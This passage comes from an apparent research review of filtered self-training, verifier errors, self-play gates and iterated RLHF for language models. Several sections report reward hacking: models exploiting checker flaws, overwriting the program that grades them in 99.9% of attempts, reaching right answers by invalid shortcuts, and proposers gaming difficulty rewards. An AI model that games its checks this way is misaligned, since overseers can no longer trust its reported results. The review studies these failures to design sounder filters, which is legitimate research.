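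In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection and kept at most ten per problem. The larger model's test accuracy was 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repeating the process helped slightly more than extra sampling. On APPS, a set of 2,342 programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round and accuracy fell in the second.

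Accuracy on the training problems kept rising in both cases, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect the smaller APPS set more. Filtering was still a clear success. With one solution per question, training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human ones. The trained model was also more likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, for every k tested, so there was no sign of a harmful loss of variety.

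Later experiments show a similar pattern. *Better, Faster* (2026) extended both methods to five rounds on medical questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose and then declined. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model that rewrites formal proofs made most of its progress in the first two or three rounds, then levelled off or got worse. Such a decline can happen without false accepts. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) warns that training on every successful proof step soon leads to stagnation and a loss of variety, even though the proof checker has verified each step.

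### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution can contain a serious mistake and still end in the right answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that people read 117 solutions with correct final answers to olympiad-style problems and found sound reasoning in only 49.6%. In one of the three groups of problems, none of the 13 solutions with the right answer had sound reasoning. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a step-by-step check of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. In the solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong.

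How often flawed reasoning reaches the right answer depends on the difficulty of the problem and the form of the answer. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If the generator reasons soundly 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, 5% of the accepted solutions are flawed. On a harder problem, where it reasons soundly only 10% of the time, 64% are flawed. If the answer to that harder problem were instead a whole number from 0 to 999, less than 1% would be flawed. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) recommends more wrong options, and more plausible ones, because flawed reasoning then leads to a wrong option more often.

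Repeated rounds tend to remove lucky guesses. On the hard five-option question, sound reasoning always passes and guesses pass one time in five, so if each new generator copies the accepted data exactly, the share of sound solutions rises from 10% to 36%, 74% and 93% over three rounds. Repeated rounds don't remove a shortcut that reliably gives the right answer. For instance, a model may work out three small cases, spot a pattern and apply it without proof. If the pattern holds for every problem in the training set, the shortcut passes as often as a proof in every round.

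Measurements during training suggest that such shortcuts matter. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), rewarding only the final answer raised a very small model's pass rate on mathematics problems from 0.33 to 0.54, while its score for valid reasoning fell from 0.56 to 0.40. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that the same kind of reward raised accuracy on questions about images, but not the share of questions with both a right answer and reasoning that supported it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on contest problems after such training. Judged by final answers alone, the model solved more problems as it was given more attempts. The number solved with valid reasoning was much lower and seemed to level off as the attempts approached 64.

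Sampling more randomly can make the problem worse. Zelikman and colleagues tried it to solve more training problems, and it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. On the addition task, the model's written working drifted into meaningless text and its progress stalled, even though that working had passed the answer check in every round.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extension called MBPP+ has about 105. Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones.

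Zhang then used GRPO to train two sets of models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, with the same 250 exercises and 400 steps. One set was rewarded using the original, weaker tests and the other using the additional, stronger ones. Training with the weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but made almost no difference to ability. On new exercises, the models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points for the gap. Both sets improved over the starting model.

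The 15.3% overstates how much wrong code the tests let through. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the additional ones, and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed for reasons unrelated to their correctness, such as faulty additional tests or time limits.

The share of false accepts didn't grow, even in a longer run of 800 steps. One reason is that a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favor it if the model can write both. The wrong programs were also too varied for the model to learn a general trick from them. For one exercise, 55 wrong programs passed the tests, and all of them were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake.

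This is encouraging, but it covers only small models on short exercises. A stronger generator may find a way to pass the check without solving the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an automated search on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. For 28.5% of those tasks, the search found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. The survey also describes an experiment in which the model could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end, the model exploited this in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

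### Mistakes by rule-based and model-based checkers

Checkers of mathematical answers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and the balance depends on their design. Rule-based checkers, which compare text or simplify formulas, err mostly by rejecting right answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the mathematical answers these checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, usually with an unexpected format, notation or language.

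These errors change with the generator. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as the generator becomes stronger, so the true-accept rate falls during successful training. The generator can also adapt to the checker's limits. In one experiment in the survey, a checker that rejected correct answers in English led a model to answer in Chinese. The answers were still correct, but the filter had unintentionally selected for language.

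Language models that compare an answer with the reference recognise more formats than rule-based checkers but accept more mistakes. On MATH problems, one such model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Because model-based checkers read text, they have some of the weaknesses of a judge. Trained models have drifted to empty answers that one of these checkers accepted.

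The damage from a faulty checker depends on more than its error rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately introduced errors into a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, according to the survey, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When it accepted such answers only 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but accuracy didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the error, and training was almost normal.

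A trick spreads only if it earns more reward than trying to solve the problem. If a model solves 70% of the tasks, using a word that the checker accepts half the time would lower its reward. On tasks that the model solves only 10% of the time, the same word would raise its reward fivefold. The trick must also appear occasionally in the model's own samples, or training cannot reinforce it. A checker's weaknesses are therefore most dangerous when the problems are hard and the generator's outputs are varied enough to include some that exploit them.

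### Hard problems that drop out

Even a perfect checker can't help with a problem that the generator never solves. In ReST-EM, only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems had at least one correct solution to train on. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found the same loss in a smaller, newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, which failed to solve 147 of 2,000 competition problems in 64 attempts each. Most of those 147 problems contributed nothing throughout training.

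Some of these problems are very hard for the model but not impossible. A problem with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of producing no correct solution in 64 attempts. Training with groups of eight samples would find a correct solution about once in 13 visits to that problem. Consistent with this, *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often show no progress for many steps and then suddenly become solvable. But more training doesn't help when the success rate is truly zero. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods learned nothing on a path-finding task that the original model never solved, although all four succeeded on an easier version.

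The limit on answer length also affects which problems drop out. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share of problems that counted as too hard for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 33.1% to 10.6%. At the lower limit, the model ran out of tokens before finishing many of its solutions, and a checker treats an unfinished solution as a failure.

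### Random checker errors on a fixed set of tasks

For random errors, there is a simple theory of how much training can tolerate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a checker that accepts good answers at a rate φ and bad ones at a rate ψ. Everything depends on the sign of the difference:

J = φ − ψ

If J is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. So in their idealised model, noise affects only the speed of learning, not the final result, as long as J stays positive. Repeated expert iteration has the same threshold if each generator copies its data exactly, because the share of good answers grows whenever φ is greater than ψ. The breakdown point for a single round also depends on how many outputs are bad at the start.

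The equation behind this result describes how the share p of bad answers to a problem changes during training:

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the generator never solves a problem, p is exactly 1 and the rate is zero. Experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model confirmed that learning reverses when J becomes negative.

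At the same J, false accepts did more harm than false rejects. In the survey's summary of these experiments, accuracy at J = 0.3 was 14.6% when most errors were false accepts and 16.0% when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8% with a correct checker. The equation suggests a reason. If 90% of answers are bad, a checker that accepts 30% of good answers and no bad ones gives J/σ = 1.76, while one that accepts every good answer and 70% of bad ones gives 0.68. The second checker rewards many bad answers along with the rare good ones, which makes the good ones harder to distinguish, so learning on a hard problem starts about 2.6 times more slowly.

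In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how verifier noise affects training, using Qwen3-8B and the MBPP exercises. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for some groups of answers, choosing new groups each time. With 15% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of training without noise. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% the score dropped substantially. The confidence intervals are several points wide, so it is uncertain exactly how much noise training can tolerate.

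Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It turns every advantage A into −A, so if this happens with probability e, the average advantage is

(1 − e) · A + e · (−A) = (1 − 2e) · A

At 15% noise, the model still receives 70% of the original signal, pointing in the right direction. Reversing 10% of individual answers or tests lowered the best score from 0.900 to between 0.85 and 0.87, in two runs of each kind. When a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the test results, the best score was 0.704. These experiments deliberately leave out persistent errors, in which a checker makes the same mistake on every answer of a certain kind.

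### A self-play loop with and without a gate

The tasks in those experiments came from people and didn't change. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which the generator wrote its own tasks. As in *Absolute Zero*, one model was both the proposer, which wrote short Python programs with inputs, and the solver, which predicted their outputs. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and reinforcement learning updated it in both roles for up to 700 steps.

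A filter between the two roles, called a gate, ran each task's program twice and admitted the task to the training pool only if the program worked and gave the same output both times. With the gate off, every proposal in a readable format entered the pool. The pool held up to 16,384 tasks, and the solver practised on a mixture of new and old ones.

The solver received either a true reward, for matching the program's output, or a self-agreement reward, equal to the share of its 16 answers that agreed with the one being scored. The proposer's reward was again one minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the program's real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

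Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations, first in Python and then in a small language with 15 operators, where every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. The original model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the small-language test.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
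| On | Real output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the model learned in every run with the gate and collapsed in every run without it, whatever the rewards. The runs without the gate also collapsed on two other tests, in which the model had to find a program's input or write code. With the gate on, changing the reward made a difference of only 0.04.

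Surprisingly, the true-answer reward failed without the gate. The proposer began to write programs whose output could change from run to run. For example, Python may print the elements of a set in a different order each time. If the reference output comes from one run, a solver that understands the program perfectly can still fail the check. Such tasks filled the pool, and the reward no longer indicated whether the solver was right. This can't happen in the small language, where repeated runs always give the same number, and the solver with a true-answer reward stayed near its starting accuracy there without the gate.

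This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, a reward with no information should leave accuracy drifting around its starting value, yet in Python accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero. Some of the unclear tasks may have rewarded a consistent bad habit.

With the self-agreement reward, training without the gate collapsed in both languages. In Python, the solver's answers agreed almost completely within about 200 steps, while nearly all were wrong. The collapse was faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used claimed ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer rewarded using real outputs writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers agree more easily. The comparison is based on two runs, so the difference in speed could be chance.

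They conclude that the gate alone is enough for stability. That is too strong as a general claim, because Shafayat and colleagues saw a self-agreement reward collapse on valid contest problems. The tasks that passed the gate may have been easier, or the runs too short for the same collapse to appear. The study also covers only one small model and two narrow kinds of task, and reports a single accuracy for each combination.

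Even with a strict gate, the model's progress eventually stopped. It was rapid for about 160 steps, then slowed while the solver practised on old tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool.

### What happens when the gate leaks

To find out how strict the gate must be, Pu and colleagues let through a share of the programs that failed its test. They used the self-agreement reward for the solver and claimed outputs for the proposer.

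| Share of failing programs admitted | Accuracy at predicting Python outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The loop went from nearly normal to complete failure between leaks of 20% and 40%. The training data showed a warning much earlier. At a leak of only 5%, the gap between the solver's self-agreement and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. A developer could have seen this by comparing the reward with real outputs, but the test score had barely moved.

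The choice of test also mattered. At a 40% leak, the average over a broader mixture of tests was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. Someone watching only that average would have missed the collapse on the task the model was practising. The average fell below its starting value only at a 70% leak.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a run that stayed strict. Yet the 5% leak in the table, which was present from the first step, was harmless. Either leaks do more damage later in training or results vary a lot between runs, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how much leakage is safe.

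### Why a loop tolerates less error

The leaky gate accepts every valid program, so φ is 1 and ψ is the size of the leak. At a 40% leak, J is still 0.6, well inside the range in which Rad and colleagues predict learning. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to feedback. On a fixed set of tasks, an error affects one update and doesn't lower the quality of the next batch of tasks. In self-play, a bad task stays in the pool, where the solver may practise on it repeatedly, and it influences the tasks the proposer writes next.

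When a filter's error rates are fixed, the invalid share of the tasks it admits grows as invalid tasks become more common. If the filter admits 40% of invalid programs and all valid ones, 9% of the admitted tasks are invalid when 20% of the proposer's programs are, and 62% when 80% are. The reward can encourage this drift, because unpredictable programs keep the solver's accuracy low and the proposer's reward is higher when the solver fails.

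Still, the two kinds of experiment aren't directly comparable. Plesner and colleagues reversed some verdicts on clear tasks, drawing new errors each time, and took the rest from real tests. The leak experiment added unclear tasks to a system whose reward never used the right answer. Some of that system's fragility could come from its reward rather than from the loop. Repeating the leak experiment with a reward based on the right answer, or with a frozen proposer, would separate the two explanations.

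### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A task can pass every validity test and still be useless for training. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this in a long self-play run on formal mathematics, described in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 Lean theorems as possible. For each theorem it hadn't yet proved, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a related, easier one for practice. Lean checked every proof, so false proofs couldn't enter the data.

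In one version, the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded. The proposer got nothing for theorems that the solver never proved or for the easiest 30%, and more for harder theorems among the rest. It learned to produce many theorems of suitable difficulty, but they became convoluted. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length, and over 80% of the theorems ended in a chain of alternatives, "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. Proving such a statement requires proving only one of the alternatives, so finding a proof can be difficult without involving any new mathematics.

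Bailey and colleagues compared this with a version in which a frozen copy of the model also rated each theorem for relevance and clarity. With the ratings, the theorems stayed similar in length and form to the originals. Fewer of them were suitable for practice, yet the solver proved more of its targets throughout training. The extrapolated curves level off at a success rate of 67.1% with the ratings and 65.5% without them. These estimates are uncertain by about 1.1 points, so the long-run benefit may be small.

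Even with the convoluted theorems, self-play did clearly better than reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. The advantage disappeared when the proposer didn't see the unsolved theorems and received only the difficulty reward. It then wrote many provable theorems that didn't help with the targets. Freezing the proposer stopped it from exploiting the reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote and ran short of useful practice.

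The solver can also leave the proposer without a reward signal. When the solver was trained with a method similar to GRPO, its proofs lost variety until it either always or never proved a given theorem. The proposer received no reward in either case, so it stopped improving, and self-play ended up no better than training on the original theorems.

*CompassPlay* (2026) points out a more basic reason that success rates are a poor measure of a task's value. Two tasks that the solver completes equally often can exercise different skills, and only one of those skills may help with the problems developers care about. Confirming that a solution is correct doesn't show whether the model needed the practice.

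## Which filter designs stay accurate as the generator drifts?

Some tasks have an exact check, such as the gate that runs each proposed program twice, but most text does not. Without one, developers can update the filter as the generator changes, limit how far the generator moves, or bring in information from outside the loop. They can also measure the filter's errors in every round and stop when it fails.

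### Retraining the reward model on fresh labels

The most direct way to update a reward model is to label some of the generator's new answers and retrain the model on them. Unlike reweighting old comparisons, this adds information about new kinds of answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining over four rounds, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labelers.

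In each round, the current generator wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. A new reward model learned from these comparisons. Reinforcement learning then optimized the 410-million-parameter generator against the reward model for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Most designs had eight runs.

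The first round ended in severe overoptimization, with the gold score dropping below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at the same divergence with all three ways of choosing the reward model's training data, as long as the generator restarted from its original version every round. Pooling all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest comparisons worked worst, and a fixed-size sample from all rounds was only slightly better.

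These results partly separate the value of fresh data from the value of more data. The latest-only reward model had no more comparisons in the fourth round than in the first, so its improvement must come from their freshness. The pooled model had four times as many in the fourth round as in the first. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so some of the benefit of pooling may reflect how little data the first round had.

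The gains faded after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization after four. More rounds might not remove it. Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated retraining provably converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the generator's output. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, because a slight change in scores can make a completely different answer the best one.

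Suppose a reward model favors long answers by 1 point. The generator then makes its answers too long, and the next comparisons favor short answers by 1.2 points. If every retraining overcorrects by the same factor, the preference for long answers goes 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and never settles. If the reward model instead fits the average of all comparisons so far, the sequence is 1, −0.1, −0.03, −0.01. Wolf and colleagues don't report such a cycle, but the risk of one is another reason to keep old comparisons.

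Pooling makes reward-model training take longer each round, though at this scale all four rounds took only about 35 hours on one processor. With human labelers, the comparisons would probably cost more than the computing. The method also can't adjust to drift within a round, because the comparisons always come from the generator as it was before the latest optimization. It can also miss rare exploits. An exploit that appears in one answer in 10,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among the 2,000 answers that the gold model compares.

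### Combining reward models and restarting the generator

Developers can also keep the old reward models and combine them. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores, using the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and merging the models by averaging their weights. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores and merging the models did about as well as the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and worst-case optimization improved the most and came close to pooling the comparisons by the fourth round.

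Averaging and worst-case optimization fail differently. Suppose an exploit scores 10 under one of four reward models and 0 under the others, while an honest answer scores 2 under all of them. The exploit has the higher average, 2.5 to 2, but the lower minimum, 0 to 2. However, using the lowest score also means that a new kind of good answer can be rejected because one outdated reward model scores it poorly. Both methods require running every reward model on every answer, while a merged model takes no more compute to run than a single one. None of the three protects against an error that all the reward models share.

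Restarting the generator from the original model in every round was the safest approach. When training continued from the previous round's generator, the generator overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

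The selection formulas suggest why. If aₜ(x) is the acceptance probability in round t, a generator that is never reset approaches

p₀(x) · a₁(x) · a₂(x) · … · aₜ(x)

up to a constant, so it retains the effects of every earlier filter's mistakes. A restarted generator that trains only against the newest filter approaches p₀(x) · aₜ(x). *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) makes a similar argument for image generators: without a tie to the original model, repeated updates concentrate the output on whatever scores highest.

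A restart discards progress along with unwanted behavior, and the developers have to repeat the optimization. It also doesn't clean the data. STaR and ReST-EM both retrain from the original model, but the new training examples come from the latest generator, so any exploit in those examples remains after the restart.

### Training the filter alongside the generator

Developers can update the filter throughout training instead of waiting for the end of a round. *CoRe* (2026), which studies video generators, argues that the main problem with a fixed reward model is its lack of supervision on the new kinds of output that optimization produces, rather than its initial inaccuracy. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls updating the generator and reward model together an important remedy for drift, and describes versions in which the two compete in a game. How well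 this approach works depends largely on who or what labels the new outputs.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from a rule-based answer checker. On a test set of mathematics answers, the checker accepted only 63% of the right answers but only 3% of the wrong ones. In each training step, a language model rewrote an accepted answer to reach a wrong result, and the reward model learned to score the original higher. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

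| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model trained alongside | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The table gives 38.9% for Qwen, but the five scores behind that figure average 29.2%, so the collapse may have been even worse than the table shows. Around step 120, the fixed reward model's scores jumped to nearly the maximum while test accuracy fell. With joint training, the scores stayed near the middle of the range.

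Joint training clearly prevented the collapse. But it beat the rule-based checker by only half a point, so it adds little where such a checker exists, and it can't be used without one. The updated reward model stayed about 90% accurate on a fixed test set, which is reassuring, but that test doesn't measure its accuracy on the generator's latest answers. The wrong examples were also edited versions of right answers rather than the generator's own mistakes, so a new exploit might never be labeled.

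In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), one model both solved problems and checked answers, with no outside labels. If at least 60% of its solutions to a problem agreed, the majority answer counted as correct and helped train the checking role. If fewer than 40% agreed, the checking role picked one of the leading answers, or skipped the problem if it accepted none. When agreement was between these thresholds, the majority answer trained only the solving role.

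When Li and colleagues froze the checker, its error rate rose above 35% as the solver improved, but the rate fell very low when they trained it jointly with the solver. On the 2025 AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 18.2% accuracy with joint training and 9.8% with the frozen checker. Ordinary training on majority answers reduced its accuracy from 7.8% to 3.3%, while training on true answers raised it to 22.5%.

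This is good evidence that a frozen judge can become a bottleneck, but joint training still depends on the model's confident answers being right. If 60% of the solutions share one wrong answer, the checker learns to mark it correct. The training also covered only one pass over 14,000 problems, or about 440 batches. The most stable self-agreement run in He and colleagues' experiments lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing, so a longer test could turn out differently.

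The most ambitious example is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a system for written proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a model called the verifier learned to predict the scores. The verifier could predict the right score while inventing errors, so Shao and colleagues also trained it to check whether the errors reported in a proof analysis were real. In each round, the improved generator wrote new proofs, which became training data for the next verifier.

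Labeling these proofs by hand became too slow, so the verifier analyzed each proof many times, and further checks tested the errors it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine error, the proof received a 1. Developers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

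The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, as graded by mathematicians. The method can therefore work on problems that require more than short answers. Shao and colleagues did not compare the updated verifier with a frozen one, so it is unclear how much the updates contributed. They write that the automatic labels matched expert judgments well but give no figure.

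Repeated analysis catches errors that the verifier detects only some of the time. If it detects a particular flaw in 20% of independent readings, the chance of missing that flaw every time is 11% over ten readings and 1% over twenty. If it never detects a flaw, more readings don't help, and the flawed proof gets the top label and trains the next verifier to accept similar proofs. The generator also starts each round as a copy of the verifier, so the two are likely to miss some of the same flaws.

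### Keeping human data

Wei and Zhang's experiments showed that keeping human data limits drift but doesn't correct the filter. How much the human data helps depends partly on whether new data replaces the old or accumulates alongside it.

Suppose a model estimates an average from n human samples, generates n new samples around its estimate, and then estimates the average again. If the new samples replace the old ones, every round adds an independent random error, so after t rounds the variance of the estimate is t times its initial value. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the unlimited growth of error in one of Shumailov and colleagues' proofs to this wandering of the average. If the model instead keeps all the samples, the batch from round t is only 1/t of the total, and the variance is

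(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

where σ² is the variance of a single sample. The sum never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds follow.

A biased filter weakens this protection. Suppose it shifts the average of each new batch by an amount b in the same direction. After 49 filtered rounds, the estimate has moved by 49b if new data replace old. If the data accumulate, it has moved by only 3.5b, but it continues to move, ever more slowly, without a limit. If human samples instead make up a fixed share h of every training set, the shift can't exceed

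b · (1 − h)/h

which is 9b for a share of 10% and b for a share of 50%. A fixed share therefore sets a limit, but a small share sets a loose one.

Accumulation may help less if the training set stays the same size. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, found that mixing in text from earlier generations of a model made little difference compared with using only the latest. They suggest that earlier experiments showed a larger benefit because the models in them were trained on all the available data.

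Human data is most useful when it covers what the generator is losing. Ordinary web text won't restore a missing kind of geometry proof, for example. New web text may also include machine-written material, so less of it may be human-written than developers think.

### A small supply of outside answers

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) examines how little outside information a generator needs to keep improving. In the paper's procedure, the generator attempts every problem k times, and an exact check keeps the correct answers. An outside source then answers the problems the generator failed. Only a share β of these outside answers has to be right, and nobody has to identify which ones. The next generator trains on the generator's correct answers and all the outside answers.

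If β is above zero, the procedure provably converges to a generator that solves almost every training problem. To reduce the error rate to ε, it needs at most about

log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, where α is the total weight of the outside answers in each round's data. With β = 0.1 and α = ε = 0.05, that is 58 rounds. For 7,000 problems, the theorem also requires about 170 attempts per problem in each round.

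The procedure tolerates wrong outside answers because the check rejects copies of them and accepts copies of right ones. Once a right answer enters the data, the next generator will sometimes reproduce it, so right answers accumulate. This requires an exact check, a generator that reproduces its training data perfectly, and an outside source that keeps getting a share β right as the remaining problems become harder.

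The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for five rounds on school mathematics and short Python exercises.

| Training data | GSM8K test | MBPP test |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Own answers, unfiltered | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Own answers, filtered | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Filtered, plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |
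| Filtered, plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |

In mathematics, the outside answers clearly improved results, and directing them to failed problems helped a little more. A harsher version, in which half of the outside answers were wrong, still reached 43.8%. In programming, the outside answers gave almost no benefit on new exercises, perhaps because there were only 374 exercises to train on.

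However, the "outside" source was the original Gemma model, with a fixed budget of 56,000 attempts per round in mathematics. That allows eight attempts at each of the 7,000 problems, or about 50 each if only 1,100 remain unsolved. In the version shown in the table, Amin and colleagues also kept any correct attempts. The experiment therefore shows the value of concentrating attempts on hard problems, which counters the narrowing caused by filtering, but it provides only indirect evidence about new information from people. If the check lets wrong answers through, the outside answers offer no protection against the generator's own exploits.

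*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to concentrate on failures. Training Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic data strengthened some of its existing skills, such as handling data and money, and weakened others, such as algebra and scheduling. An average score would have hidden this split. The researchers estimated these skills from patterns of right and wrong answers, using a statistical model from educational testing.

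The generator then wrote new questions about its weak skills, and only those on which its answers moderately disagreed were kept. A stronger outside model checked the answers and put them into a standard form. Each new model started from the same base and trained on all the verified data so far. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on four tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%. Training on human data reached 71.9%, and a standard method in which the model writes questions freely reached 71.5%. The gains are modest, and they depend on having an outside model that is still stronger than the generator.

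### Resampling with a detector of machine text

A detector of machine-written text can raise the human share of a training set when nobody knows which texts people wrote. (Inside a closed loop, developers already know which texts their generator produced.) Drayson and colleagues trained a detector with 150 million parameters on human text and the output of 27 language models. It gives each text x a probability q(x) of being machine-written. They then drew a new training set from the mixed pool, with each text's chance of selection proportional to

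(1 − q(x))ᵇ

The exponent b, about 7.5, corrects for the detector's tendency to label text as machine-written. It also gives a text with a q of 0.2 more than 30,000 times the weight of one with a q of 0.8. No text could enter the training set more than ten times.

The generators were GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). In one test, about a third of the pool was human text. After nine further generations, GPT-2's perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 29.2 to 31.3 without the detector, but only to 29.5 with it. SmolLM2's rose from 13.4 to 14.0 without the detector and to 13.5 with it.

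With equal amounts of human and machine text, resampling did better than removing all the machine text. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that some synthetic text is valuable. But their method also drew a training set one and a half times the size of the pool, which is three times the size of its human part, so some of the advantage could come from more training.

The detector's accuracy was 94.8% on familiar kinds of text and 86.1% on text from new domains and an unseen model, GPT-4. But during repeated training without the detector, the generated text became easier to detect as it moved away from human writing, so a detector is well suited to the drift of model collapse.

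Drift towards more human-like text is harder to handle, and resampling encourages it. The machine texts most likely to enter the training set are those that the detector mistakes for human ones, so the next generator learns to write more of them. This could compound the detector's errors, just as repeated filtering compounds exploits. The experiments may have been too short to show this, and restarting from the original model in every generation slowed any adaptation. Developers could retrain the detector on new machine text, which needs no manual labelling, but no detector could recognise text from a generator that matched human writing perfectly. The detector also doesn't measure truth, so it may reject a correct proof written by a machine and accept a human mistake.

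### Comparing whole batches

The same experiments show why a filter needs a test of the whole batch. Drayson and colleagues measured phrase variety within each text and MAUVE, a score of up to 100 that compares the distributions of human and machine text. When generators trained only on their predecessors' output, the results depended heavily on the sampling method.

| Generator and sampling method | Variety within texts, start → end | MAUVE, start → end |
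|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged probabilities | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.2 → 7.2 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 91.5 → 21.7 |

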